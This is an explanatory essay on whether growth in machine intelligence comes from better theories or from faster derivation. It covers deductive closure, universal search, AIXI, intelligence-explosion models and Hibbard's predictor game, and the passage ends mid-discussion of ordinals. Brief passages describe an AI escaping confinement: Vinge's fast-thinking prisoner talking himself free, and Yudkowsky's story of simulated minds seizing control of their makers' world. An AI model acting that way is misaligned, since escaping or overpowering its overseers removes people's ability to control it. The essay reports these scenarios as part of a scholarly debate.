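# Measuring growth in machine intelligence: better theories or faster derivation

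## What is the difference between a better theory and a faster derivation?

A machine that answers questions by reasoning can improve by starting from better premises or by deriving the consequences of its existing premises faster. Extra speed gives it sooner the answers it would have reached anyway, given enough time. With new premises, it can reach answers that it could never have derived from the old ones, though it may also lose some answers it could reach before. Logicians, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about which kind of improvement makes a system more intelligent. This disagreement affects forecasts of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by machines improving machines, because forecasters have to decide what counts as a rise in intelligence.

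### Theory, derivation and deductive closure

A theory here is whatever a system draws its conclusions from, such as the axioms of a branch of mathematics, a hypothesis in physics, or the model a program has learned from data. Derivation is the work of getting from the theory to its conclusions by proof, calculation or search. The deductive closure of a theory T, often written Cn(T), is everything that follows from T, whether or not anyone has derived it yet. At any moment, a machine working on T has derived finitely many conclusions, all of which lie in Cn(T) if it reasons correctly. The machine adds conclusions as it runs, but Cn(T) stays the same until the theory changes.

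Take a machine that predicts where the planets will be. Its theory consists of Kepler's three laws, together with the size, shape and timing of each orbit. Each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus; the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times; and the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of half the long axis of its orbit. To find Mars on a given night, the machine first computes an angle M that grows evenly with time. The law of areas then yields the equation

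M = E − e sin E

Here e measures how far the ellipse departs from a circle (0.093 for Mars), and E is an auxiliary angle that fixes the planet's place on the ellipse. No simple formula gives E from M, so the machine starts with an estimate of E and refines it. In each round, it computes M + e sin E from the current estimate and uses the result as the next one. For Mars, about eight rounds give E to ten decimal places. A processor a thousand times faster, running the same program, finishes the table of positions a thousand times sooner, with the same entries.

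A machine given Newton's laws of motion and gravitation instead of Kepler's laws can still derive orbits very close to ellipses. Under Newton's law of gravitation, any two bodies attract each other with a force that grows with their masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. The machine can therefore also derive the open paths of some comets, which no ellipse fits, and the tides, which occur because the Moon pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on the far side. The machine with Kepler's laws could not derive anything about the tides, however long it ran.

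Newton's theory also contradicts Kepler's. In it, the planets pull one another off their ellipses, and the constant in Kepler's third law depends slightly on the planet's own mass. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, which makes its twelve-year orbit roughly two days shorter than Kepler's law predicts when calibrated on the Earth. So Newton's closure leaves out some of Kepler's conclusions, because they are false.

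### Four changes a system can undergo

The planetary machine can change in four ways that are worth keeping apart.

1. A speed-up leaves the theory alone and delivers each conclusion sooner, as the faster processor does.
2. A lemma or a definition shortens derivations but implies nothing new. The angle E is a definition: whatever an astronomer states with its help, he can restate at greater length without it. A lemma is a result that the machine derives once and then reuses. The calculus that the machine already has implies that a correction along the tangent of the curve roughly doubles the number of correct decimals in each round, so that three rounds do the work of eight. (Mathematicians call this Newton's method, but it has nothing to do with his theory of gravitation.)
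3. An extension adds an axiom or hypothesis that the theory did not imply. Suppose the machine keeps Kepler's laws and adds a rule that high water in each port follows the Moon's passage by a fixed interval. It can now predict tides, roughly, and it has lost nothing.
4. A correction withdraws a conclusion. The machine might stop applying Kepler's constant to Jupiter and put nothing in its place.

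The move from Kepler to Newton is an extension and a correction at once, as large changes in science tend to be.

A speed-up is the clear case of faster derivation, and the addition of a true and independent hypothesis is the clear case of a better theory. Lemmas and definitions are harder to place. A lemma already belonged to the closure, Cn(T), and a definition adds no new conclusion that the old vocabulary could express. (Logicians call this sort of addition a conservative extension.) Yet either may greatly expand what a machine can derive in the time it has, since a good lemma can make an impractically long calculation manageable. If improving a theory means changing what it allows one to conclude, then lemmas fall on the side of derivation. That is perhaps a little unfair to lemmas, because finding the right auxiliary angle looks much more like insight than speed.

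Corrections cause a different difficulty, because they shrink the closure. If a theory is measured by how much follows from it, every withdrawn error counts as a loss. The problem is worst for a theory that contradicts itself, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement. Such a theory has the largest possible closure, so repairing it would count as the greatest possible loss. A measure of intelligence based on the quality of theories therefore has to consider whether they are true as well as how much follows from them.

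### Why derivation can give knowledge

Derivation can count as growth, because it is odd to credit someone who has only the premises with information that nobody could extract from them in a feasible amount of time. The opposing argument is that whoever has the premises already has the conclusion. The usual view of deduction supports this argument, since it treats the information in the conclusion as part of the information in the premises. *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction*, by D'Agostino and Floridi, points out that this view clashes with two results about computation. First, in first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some", no procedure can decide for every statement whether it follows from given premises. Second, in Boolean logic, which handles only "and", "or" and "not", a procedure exists (try every combination of true and false), but the number of combinations doubles with each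 added statement, and three hundred statements already give more combinations than the observable universe has atoms. Mathematicians suspect, but have not proved, that no method avoids this kind of increase in all cases.

The phrase "scandal of deduction" comes from the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka, who complained that philosophers had no account of what deduction adds. He proposed separating depth information, which deduction never increases, from surface information, which grows as a reasoner discovers that a possibility that seemed open is contradictory. But his measure covers only some deductions, and by that measure deductions in Boolean logic add no information. The published version of the later paper, D'Agostino and Floridi (2009), addresses Boolean logic. It grades inferences by their use of "virtual information", meaning assumptions that a reasoner makes temporarily, such as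 supposing first that a statement is true and then that it is false. The more deeply these assumptions are nested, the more computation the reasoning may take. On an account like this, a derivation can be informative in proportion to its difficulty, even though it doesn't change which statements follow from the premises.

Newton's theory of gravity, published in 1687, and the records of earlier sightings together implied when Halley's comet would next pass the Sun. Nobody knew that date with any precision until 1758, when Alexis Clairaut, Jérôme Lalande and Nicole-Reine Lepaute spent months calculating by hand how far Jupiter and Saturn would delay the comet. The date they predicted was about a month late. They used no new law of nature, but they clearly learned something.

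Epistemologists draw much the same distinction when they discuss whether knowledge is closed under entailment. The simplest closure principle holds that whoever knows p also knows everything p entails. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure Principles* rejects it because any known proposition entails every complicated theorem of logic, and a person may not believe or even understand such a theorem. A more careful version, which Alspector-Kelly sets out in *Epistemic Closure*, adds the derivation as a condition. It holds that a person who knows p, and believes q because p deductively implies it, also knows q.

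Formal work on knowledge often deliberately leaves out the step from premises to consequences. It assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent knows every consequence of what it knows. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) adopts a version of this assumption. Its agents know all logical truths, and if they know A and know that A implies B, then they know B. They also know only truths, and a computer program could list everything they know. Alexander defends the idealization as a simplification, arguing that the noise of real-world reasoners would otherwise hide the structure of knowledge. This is reasonable for his purpose.

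It does settle part of the dispute in advance. Two such agents with the same theory know the same things, however fast their programs run, so any difference in what they know must come from their theories. Corrections are also ruled out, since an agent that knows only truths has no errors to withdraw. Of the four changes, only extension is left. A measure built on such agents can be a good measure of theories, but it isn't evidence that speed is unimportant, because the model leaves speed out.

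### How the distinction entered writing on machine intelligence

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers date it to 1965), the earliest text in the debate, mostly does not distinguish better theories from faster derivation. Its author, the statistician Irving John Good, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, which covers both. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He did see a difference when comparing people with the computers of his day. In a line from organism.earth's collection of his quotations, he gave machines the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation and people the advantage in imagination.

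In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993) used "weak superhumanity" to mean a mind like ours that thinks much faster. He thought even this could be dangerous, since a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would soon find a way to talk himself free. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than faster thinking, though Vinge admitted that he could not say precisely what. To illustrate the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence rested on the weak model and that the strong one was the better guide.

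Vinge's dog example is persuasive, but it does not isolate derivation. A dog that lives for a thousand years gains a thousand years of experience, which can change a theory. Vinge holds fixed the dog's way of learning and thinking, which is different from holding its premises fixed. A skeptic about speed could accept his conclusion and still not know whether the dog lacks the right concepts or the means to acquire them.

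The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) wrote in *The Singularity* that an intelligence explosion and a speed explosion are logically independent, though they work well together. Suppose that a machine needs two years of its own time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent, and that every successor can do the same. The generations then take two years, one year, half a year and so on by an outside clock, so infinitely many fit into four years, though Chalmers adds that physics would stop the process somewhere. He assumed that an increase in speed alone is not an increase in intelligence. He also assumed for the time being that some measure assigns an intelligence value to any system, without which "10 percent more intelligent" would have no meaning.

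In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter noticed how much depended on those assumptions. He remarked that Chalmers had cleverly avoided defining intelligence, and he asked what could explode, including whether a program that behaves exactly like another but runs faster is any more intelligent. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the distinction its best-known names. A speed superintelligence does what a human intellect does, only much faster, while a quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom added a collective kind, made up of many lesser minds working together.

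None of these authors equates the alternative to speed with better theories. Vinge did not describe strong superhumanity, and "quality" could cover a cleverer search method as easily as a truer set of premises. Chalmers thought the main bottleneck in AI was finding the right algorithms, and an algorithm may improve derivation, theory or both. Alexander's proposal is more definite because it ranks agents by what they know.

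### What a measure of growth needs

Any measure of growth needs a quantity, a scale and a way to observe the quantity. The quantity is easy to name for derivation. It is the time or number of steps a system takes to get from its theory to a stated conclusion. Comparing three rounds with eight is a measurement of this kind, but the result holds only for that equation and that planet, and other problems could give a different ratio.

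A measure of theories has to specify which conclusions count and how much each is worth. Counting conclusions can't separate Kepler's laws from Newton's, since each set has infinitely many, and checking whether one theory's conclusions include all of the other's doesn't help when the two contradict each other. Hutter similarly complains that a machine is not very intelligent if it just produces one true statement after another, with no priorities and no use for them. Theorem provers could already do that when he wrote. A measure may also have to rank systems that have no natural order. Alexander concedes that one agent may be more intelligent than another in some ways and less in others, and he compares his measure to an IQ test, which still assigns a single number.

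The scale matters too, since, as Hutter shows, a change of scale can turn bounded progress into an infinite rise.

The two kinds of growth are easiest to confuse in observation. An observer can measure a system's speed but cannot see its closure directly, only the conclusions it has reached so far. When a system answers a question for the first time, it may have changed its theory, or it may have finished a long derivation from the old one. The natural test is to give the earlier version more time. If it then finds the answer too, the later version was only faster. If it does not, the observer has learned little, because the answer might have come later, and the undecidability of first-order logic means that no general procedure can rule this out. For the planetary machine, one can settle the matter by reading the premises, since Kepler's laws contain nothing about the sea. A model learned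 from data has no such list of premises, so the observer has little evidence except its answers and how long they took.

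## Is intelligence at bottom speed of derivation, and how would its growth be measured?

The case for treating intelligence as speed of derivation starts from the theorem that, for one large class of problems, a single fixed program eventually solves every problem that has a solution. If an earlier version of a system would always have found the answer eventually, it lacked only time.

The class consists of problems whose answers a computer can check. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, give as examples code that has to pass tests, a theorem for which there is a proof checker, and a protein shape that has to minimize an energy function. A machine can solve any of these by generating candidates until the checker accepts one. It could prove a theorem this way without having learned any mathematics, and its proof would be as correct as a mathematician's, but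 only the mathematician would finish in a reasonable time. Achille and Soatto title one section "Intelligence is about time", and they would measure intelligent behavior by the rate of success per unit of time or computation.

### Universal search

The time needed to try answers one by one doubles with every bit added to the answer. Trying programs instead is often much faster. In 1973, the Soviet mathematician Levin stated in a short paper, *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, that every problem of this kind has an algorithm that is optimal up to a constant factor and a small additive term. His method, now called universal search, has four steps.

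1. Write every possible program as a string of bits, in a code where no program is the beginning of another.
2. Run all the programs in parallel, and give a program of length l the fraction 2^(−l) of the computing time. The code guarantees that these fractions add up to at most one.
3. Whenever a program produces an output, check whether it solves the problem.
4. Stop at the first output that passes.

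The check is necessary because the output of an arbitrary program could be anything. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the time bound. If a program p of length l(p) solves the problem, then

search time ≤ 2^l(p) × t(p)

where t(p) is the running time of p plus the time to check its output. The reason is simple: p gets one step in every 2^l(p), so it has had all the steps it needs by the time the search has taken 2^l(p) × t(p). The bound holds for every program that solves the problem, including programs that nobody has thought of.

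An ordinary computer cannot run infinitely many programs at once, so a practical version works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program shorter than i bits for 2^(i−l) steps, where l is the program's length in bits, restarting each one from the beginning. A program of 3 bits gets two steps in phase 4, four in phase 5 and eight in phase 6. If this program needs eight steps to find the answer and have it checked, the search ends in phase 6 at the latest. The six phases together take at most 126 steps, about twice the 64 that the formula gives.

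The factor 2^l(p) becomes enormous for longer programs. If the best program for a problem is 40 bits long and runs for a million steps, universal search may take about 10^18 steps, or 35 years on a machine that does a billion steps per second. A machine a thousand times faster would need 13 days. But 40 bits is only five letters of ordinary text, and each additional bit doubles the search time.

Someone who thinks intelligence is speed can accept all this and hold that knowledge is valuable because it makes the factor smaller. Achille and Soatto credit Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of induction, with observing that a solver with experience of earlier problems can write useful programs more briefly, for example by reusing parts of old ones. The solver then finds them sooner. Learning in this setting doesn't make any new problem solvable, since universal search could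 already solve them all.

Universal search is useful only if proposed answers can be checked quickly. Hutter knew of no way, for example, to check the product of two large matrices (tables of numbers) faster than by multiplying them. His own algorithm avoids this problem by searching for proofs. It spends a tenth of its time listing all the proofs from fixed axioms and picking out those that show a program computes the right function within a certain time. It spends another tenth calculating these time limits for the problem at hand, and the rest running the program with the lowest limit found so far. For large problems, the total time is at most about five times the limit for the fastest such program, plus a constant. The constant doubles with each additional bit in the proof's length, and Hutter calls such bounds "tremendous".

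The algorithm excludes any program that can't be proved correct from the axioms, however fast and reliable, so even here the achievable speed depends on a theory.

A similar point applies to universal search, where the checker contains the theory. A checker for proofs from Kepler's laws will never accept a proof about the tides, so a search that relies on it will never find one. And no program can check next year's tide table until those tides have been observed. Achille and Soatto call their setting "admittedly narrow" because most real problems also require learning from data, and sometimes the standard of success has to be learned too. Their argument shows that time is the only obstacle once someone has supplied a correct checker, but it doesn't show that more time is enough to produce the checker.

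### AIXI and unlimited computation

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes AIXI, an ideal agent that seems to close this gap because it needs no ready-made theory of its surroundings. In each cycle, AIXI chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward. At the start, it considers every program that could be producing its observations and gives shorter programs more weight. As observations come in, it discards the programs that would have produced something else. It then calculates the total reward each action would lead to, averaged over the surviving programs by weight, and takes the action with the highest average.

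If the world is computable, the correct description of it is on AIXI's list of hypotheses from the start, so AIXI never has to invent one. It learns only by calculating from what it observes. It also gets the highest possible score on Shane Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure, which averages an agent's success over all computable environments. Anyone who accepts AIXI as the ideal might conclude that real systems fall short of it mainly because they compute too slowly.

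The rules of chess are a complete theory of the game and imply a perfect strategy, which a player could find by following every line of play to its end. No computer can do this in practice, so chess programs have improved by deriving more from the same rules in the time available. In his 2012 article, Hutter says that if intelligence has an upper bound, beyond it intelligences could differ only in speed and available information.

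AIXI supports the speed view less than it seems to, though. It is uncomputable, so no finite increase in speed turns an ordinary computer into AIXI. Hutter also defines a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only strategies that a program of at most l bits can carry out within t steps per cycle. He argues that it does at least as well as any other agent within those limits. Its computing time is of the order of t × 2^l, which is exponential in l, as in universal search. A faster computer does more than finish the same computation sooner, because it allows a larger l and so lets the agent consider strategies it previously left out.

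Hutter also notes that unlimited computation would not make AI trivial. It would solve chess, but driving a car or surviving in nature would remain difficult, partly because nobody has defined these problems precisely. In AIXI, the definition comes from outside, as a reward. More computation also can't supply observations that AIXI hasn't made.

### Speed that feeds on itself

If computers design computers, an increase in speed can lead to the next one. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, turned this idea into a model. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting machines that do the work of human scientists, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and R the rate of spending on machine scientists. Then

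dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

By the first equation, spending adds scientists, and it adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. By the second, computing gets cheaper at a percentage rate that is proportional to the number of scientists. Solomonoff chose A = 0.1733 so that the original community on its own would double x every four years. Together, the equations give

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Here the rate of increase grows with c², rather than with c as in exponential growth, so c becomes infinite at a finite date. Solomonoff found that this takes 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. An exact solution gives about a tenth of a year less in each case. R = 1 means that a year's spending at the initial price would buy machines equal to the whole human community.

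Solomonoff used the middle case for his forecast. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would then cost 100 billion dollars, falling to 100 million after forty more years of progress. At that point, someone spending ten million dollars a year would be about eleven years from the "infinity point". Solomonoff did not believe the infinity would occur. An infinite result usually means that the equations no longer hold, and he pointed out that computing had kept getting cheaper only because radically new technologies kept arriving. He still thought hundredfold growth in those eleven years very likely.

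In Solomonoff's model, c is the number of scientists, so the model would work just as well if that number grew and each scientist thought at the old pace. It is nonetheless usually cited as an argument about speed. The machines also have to exist first, and Solomonoff thought this required a general theory of problem solving. He thought the theory might take one to fifty years, and he called that step the most critical bottleneck. So in his account, the acceleration follows from a better theory.

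A 1996 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, later known for his writing on the dangers of AI, is closer to pure speed. Hutter quotes it in full. Computing speed doubles every two years of work. Once machines as capable as human researchers do that work, each doubling of their speed halves the time to the next one, and the total is the same as in Chalmers's example:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years

After n doublings, the machines are 2^n times as fast and 4/2^n years remain until the limit. The tenth doubling takes less than a day and a half.

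The series assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. If each instead takes r times as much as the one before, the total time is 4/(2 − r) years for r below 2, so at r = 1.5 the limit comes after eight years instead of four. At r = 2, the growing difficulty exactly cancels the growing speed, and every doubling takes two years. Above 2, each doubling takes longer than the one before. The series also assumes that nothing has to wait for the outside world. If every new generation of chips needs half a year in a factory, no matter how fast its designers think, then doublings can never come more often than twice a year and the total time is infinite. Whether there is an explosion depends on these two assumptions, neither of which follows from the arithmetic.

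Members of the Extropian mailing list, a forum for futurists, attacked the argument almost immediately. The economist Robin Hanson (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, objected that "Computer power does not equal smartness". One reply in the thread was that the two need not be equal, because the scenario starts with machines that are already as intelligent as people, after which speed alone is enough. Eugene Leitl (1996), in the same thread, denied that computer power was doubling smoothly. He thought development had already reached a "saturation zone", and pointed out that memory bandwidth was hardly rising.

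Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, later conceded much of this. He said he had meant the series as an illustration of positive feedback and "not a technical argument", and that nothing justified extending the doubling time indefinitely. But he also thought the series understated the case, because it left out increases in intelligence beyond speed. In his later essay *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he asked how much slower chip progress would be if Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998, or how much faster with computers from 2018. He didn't know, but he did not expect progress to change in proportion to the computers' speed. This is some evidence against assuming that research speeds up in proportion to its tools, but weaker evidence about his original scenario, in which the researchers themselves speed up.

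### Is the faster program more intelligent?

In his 2012 article, Hutter gives an example in which speed makes no difference. If an agent and its environment both run a thousand times faster, they interact exactly as before. The inhabitants of a simulated world would not notice that their computer had been replaced by a faster one, though they would see our world slow down if they had a window onto it. An outside observer would see an explosion of speed, but the speedup alone would produce no new thoughts.

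But a real machine's environment doesn't speed up with it, so a machine that thinks faster can think more before a storm, rival or deadline arrives. Hutter agrees that if only the agent speeds up, it makes more intelligent decisions, as judged from its environment. It reflects more on each decision but receives less new information per unit of thought. His example shows only that speed has to be relative to something to matter.

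His question about two programs that behave alike but run at different speeds is harder to answer. Achille and Soatto would call the faster one more intelligent. They warn that a model with enough computing power can become a "savant", which solves its tasks by brute force without learning any strategy it could use elsewhere. A test that ignores time can't distinguish a savant from a system with insight.

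The example is convincing, but partly because the savant takes more steps as well as more time. If the same mathematician were simulated on two computers, one running at half the speed of the other, both simulations would go through exactly the same thoughts, and few people would call the slower one half as intelligent. Vinge mentioned the far-fetched possibility of getting a human equivalent from weaker hardware by giving up speed, and he still called the result a human equivalent. So if the faster program counts as more intelligent, it is probably because it needs fewer steps, as the planetary machine did when it replaced eight rounds of calculation with three. Hutter is skeptical even about this, since he regards needing fewer steps as another way of computing the same function faster. He concludes that it is hard to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence.

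Vinge's fast dog raises a different difficulty, because its extra speed seems to produce no new behavior. Someone who defends speed can answer that this is because a dog does not systematically go through all programs and check their outputs. A creature that did would solve every checkable problem, given enough time. In Hutter's terms, some algorithms keep producing better results with more computation, but many learning algorithms stop improving before they reach the best answer, and running them faster only gets them to the same poor result sooner.

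This reply is correct in principle but of little practical help. The bound for universal search implies that a creature with no other method would need up to 2^1000 times the running time of a 1,000-bit program to find it. No physically possible increase in speed would make up for that factor. The creature would have to start with better methods, which is what Vinge thought the dog lacked. Hutter agrees with Vinge, at least about animals, and says that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster.

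Human history also shows that progress can speed up without faster minds. A contributor quoted in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* observed that progress sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years "without any change in the cycle speed of the processors involved". Human brains stayed about as fast as before, while people became more numerous, learned to write and accumulated knowledge. This history doesn't show what would happen if minds also became faster.

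### Thinking time and evidence

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, used the word "thinkism" in 2008 for the belief that enough intelligence could solve problems by thought alone. He argued that no mind, however powerful, could work out how the human body ages just by reading the existing literature and thinking about it. Someone has to do experiments, and these are limited by the speed of processes in living cells.

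Suppose a medical discovery needs one year of thought and a four-year trial. A mind a thousand times faster finishes the thinking in about nine hours, but this only shortens the project from five years to about four. The trial limits the speedup, as the factory does in Yudkowsky's series.

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, makes a more formal argument, aimed at Bostrom's account of an intelligence explosion. He treats prediction as a central part of intelligence, and represents a predicting agent by Bayes' rule,

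P(H|D) = P(D|H) P(H) / P(D)

where H is a hypothesis and D the data. An agent can then improve its predictions in four ways. It can calculate the formula more accurately, but never better than perfectly. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could start from a better prior P(H), meaning the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before it sees any data, but Benthall says that it has no intelligent way to choose one, because everything it could base the choice on already counts as data. Finally, it can get more informative data. No such bound applies here, but the agent can't get data by modifying itself.

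Benthall combines this with Bostrom's equation, in which the rate of growth of intelligence equals the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the resistance to improvement. If recalcitrance is constant and effort grows in proportion to intelligence, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also grows in proportion to intelligence, growth eventually becomes linear, and there is no explosion. He says that this is not decisive.

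Any limit on the growth of machine intelligence may be very far away. Hardware has a maximum speed, but we can infer little from that about how much faster a system could become before reaching it. Accuracy also has room to improve, since calculating the formula exactly over all relevant hypotheses can take an impossible amount of time. A real agent may therefore have a lot of evidence it hasn't used. For example, the records that implied the return of Halley's comet existed for decades before anyone did the calculation.

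Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) makes this point with an extreme case. People living in a simulation receive a few coded pictures, at very long intervals, from the universe of its makers. The simulation runs so much faster than that universe that three days for the makers are half a billion years for the people inside. With so much time to think about each picture, they work out the physics of the makers' universe and eventually take control of events there. Yudkowsky claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame, though perhaps not as the most probable one.

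It may take very little data to think of a hypothesis, especially for a mind with time to go through the simple ones, but choosing between hypotheses can take much more. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity predict almost exactly the same fall for an apple, and no webcam could detect the difference. Astronomers found the first sign of it in a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which took many decades of careful observation to establish. However long they had thought about the apple, they would still have needed those measurements.

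So the two sides disagree less in principle than it appears. Extra thinking time helps where people have collected more evidence than they have analyzed, and in mathematics, which needs no experiments. It helps much less where several theories fit everything observed so far. Kelly has a strong argument about aging, and a story can't establish how many scientific questions resemble the alien pictures rather than aging.

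### Tests that count the agent's time

The simplest measure of growth in speed is the time that successive versions of a system take to solve the same problems. The measure also has to include failures, because a system that answered instantly and at random would do very well if its score were only the number of correct answers per second.

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) distinguishes two ways to include the agent's time in a general test. The tester can let the agent take as long as it likes and adjust its score for the resources it used, or set a fixed budget and count the reward it earns within it. The choice of method or budget can change the ranking. Suppose one system solves 60 of 100 problems in a minute each and can't solve the rest, while another solves 90 but needs an hour for each. The first wins if the budget is a minute per problem, and the second wins if it is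 an hour. A statement about growth in speed therefore needs to include the budget.

Legg and Hutter's original measure sets no time limit for the agent. To turn it into a practical test, *Universal Intelligence* (2007) suggests judging an environment's complexity by its running time as well as the length of its program. This still doesn't account for the time the agent takes.

In 2010, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a test that varies both the complexity of the environment and the time allowed. The agent starts in a simple environment for a short period. If it earns a good reward, the next environment is more complex, and the periods get longer as the test goes on. *An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011) says such "anytime" tests should suit both very slow and very fast subjects. A tester should also be able to stop them at any moment and still get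 an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. Because the test uses physical time, an agent that was lucky early on could stop acting to protect its average, and the designers adjusted the score to prevent this.

In that test, the environment still waits for the agent to move. In Vaibhav Gavane's 2013 measure of real-time intelligence, the environment can change at any step of the agent's computation, as the world does while a person is thinking. The agent's score therefore depends on its speed, without any special penalty for slowness, and on its ability to process several things in parallel.

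By tests like these, Hutter's two programs with the same behavior are not equally intelligent, and a faster processor alone can raise a system's score. But the tests do not isolate speed of derivation. An agent can earn the same score in a short period by calculating quickly or by starting with better assumptions about what kind of environment to expect.

### Hibbard's game

Bill Hibbard proposed a measure in 2011 that also counts running time, but only that of the agent's opponents. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (Alexander and Hibbard, 2021) restates it as a game between a predictor and an evader. In each round, each player chooses 0 or 1 without seeing the other's choice. The predictor wins the round if the digits match, and the evader wins if they differ. The predictor has learned that evader if the digits match in every round from some point onward.

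Some evaders are easy to learn, such as one that always plays 0 or one that always plays the opposite of the predictor's last choice. Others base their choices on long calculations. Let t(n) be the largest number of steps that an evader takes to choose its digit after n rounds. Hibbard compares t with a list of functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, none of which grows more slowly than the one before. A predictor's intelligence is the largest m such that it learns every evader whose t eventually stays below f_m.

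This definition does not include the predictor's own running time. Two predictors that make the same choices get the same score, whether a move takes a second or a century. Alexander and Hibbard note that the measures would work even for predictors that no computer could run, which have no running time at all. The evaders' running time is used only to measure how difficult they are.

A high score on Hibbard's measure requires slow play. For any predictor that runs on a computer, some evader computes the predictor's next choice and plays the other digit. This evader wins every round and needs only slightly more time than the predictor. A predictor therefore can't learn all evaders up to a certain running time unless it sometimes calculates for about that long itself. So although Hibbard's measure depends on running times, it can't be used to measure speed.

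The proof that high scores are possible uses a method much like universal search. After n rounds, the predictor simulates each of the first n programs in a list of all programs for a limited number of steps. It then finds the first program that would have made all of the evader's choices so far, and predicts that program's next choice. Each wrong program can cause at most one mistake, because that mistake rules it out. If the time limit is long enough for the given evader, the predictor eventually makes only correct predictions.

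Alexander and Hibbard argue that ranking predictors by the running times of their opponents does not depend on Hibbard's particular list of functions. His scores mean little in themselves, since a predictor that scores 8 may be slightly or enormously better than one that scores 7. All sufficiently good predictors also get the same score, infinity. No program can calculate the score in general, because it could then decide which programs eventually halt, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

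Real numbers can't fully solve the problem of scale. Suppose a measure gives larger real numbers to faster-growing functions and has no upper limit. Then one can pick a function that scores above 1, another that scores above 2, and so on, and construct a function that eventually outgrows them all. Its score would have to be larger than every whole number, which is impossible for a real number.

The paper therefore considers several other scales. One is big-O notation, which computer scientists usually use to classify running times by comparison with functions such as n² or n³. It is precise and familiar, but it sorts predictors into overlapping classes instead of giving each a number. A second option uses ordinals, which extend the counting numbers beyond infinity. The first infinite ordinal is ω, and in the slow-growing hierarchy, ω corresponds to the function n, ω² to n² and ω^ω to n^n.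 The fast-growing hierarchy starts with n + 1, and each further step applies the previous function n times, which gives 2n and then 2^n × n. It can rank predictors that are much better, but it distinguishes between them more coarsely. Both hierarchies assign infinity to any predictor good enough to go beyond their last level. Hyperreal and surreal numbers, which include infinitely large quantities, allow perfectly fine-grained distinctions, but they depend on a mathematical object that nobody can explicitly construct, although it provably exists.

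Alexander and Hibbard also ask how a general AI might play if ordered to act as a predictor. They think it might go through all the functions it knows to be computable for every input, using each in turn as a time limit for the evader. Its score would then depend on how fast-growing a function it could recognize as computable for every input. A faster processor would not let it recognize any function that it could not recognize from the same mathematical theory with unlimited time.

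## Can the strength of a system's mathematical theory be measured, and can the system raise it?

A predictor's score in Hibbard's game depends on which functions its mathematical theory lets it recognize as computable. Alexander's 2019 measure scores the theory directly, without a game. It ranks an idealized agent by the ordinals that the agent knows to be ordinals.

An ordinal gives the length of a well-ordering, a line of objects in which you can't step backwards forever. The first infinite ordinal is ω. It is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and ω·2 comes after all of those. The first step back from position ω lands on some whole number, which leaves only finitely many steps. Every descending sequence of ordinals also ends, and Alexander's main argument depends on this. He uses only computable ordinals, those for which a program can generate a well-ordering of that length.

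### Programs that print programs

Alexander names ordinals with programs that print other programs. A program is a notation if everything it prints is a notation, and its ordinal is the smallest one above the ordinals of all the programs it prints. The definition starts with programs that print nothing, which meet the condition automatically. Only programs built up from these qualify, so a program that prints a copy of itself is not a notation.

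| Program | What it prints | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| End | nothing | 0 |
| Print "End" | the program for 0 | 1 |
| Print the program for 1 | the program for 1 | 2 |
| Start with "End"; forever print the current program, then put another Print command around it | the programs for 0, 1, 2, ... | ω |
| Print the program for ω | the program for ω | ω + 1 |
| Run the same loop, starting with the program for ω | the programs for ω, ω + 1, ω + 2, ... | ω·2 |
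| Write out the loop again and again, each time starting it with the program written last | the programs for ω, ω·2, ω·3, ... | ω² |

Someone whose only idea is to add another Print command can go from 2 to 3 to 4 indefinitely without reaching ω. Reaching ω takes the idea of a loop that adds the commands. Restarting the loop from its own result gives ω·2, ω·3 and so on, but never ω². Reaching ω² takes the further idea of using the text of one loop as the material for another. More ideas lead to ω³, ω^ω and taller and taller towers of ω. The ordinal ε₀ (epsilon-zero), the first that satisfies ε₀ = ω^ε₀, lies beyond all these towers.

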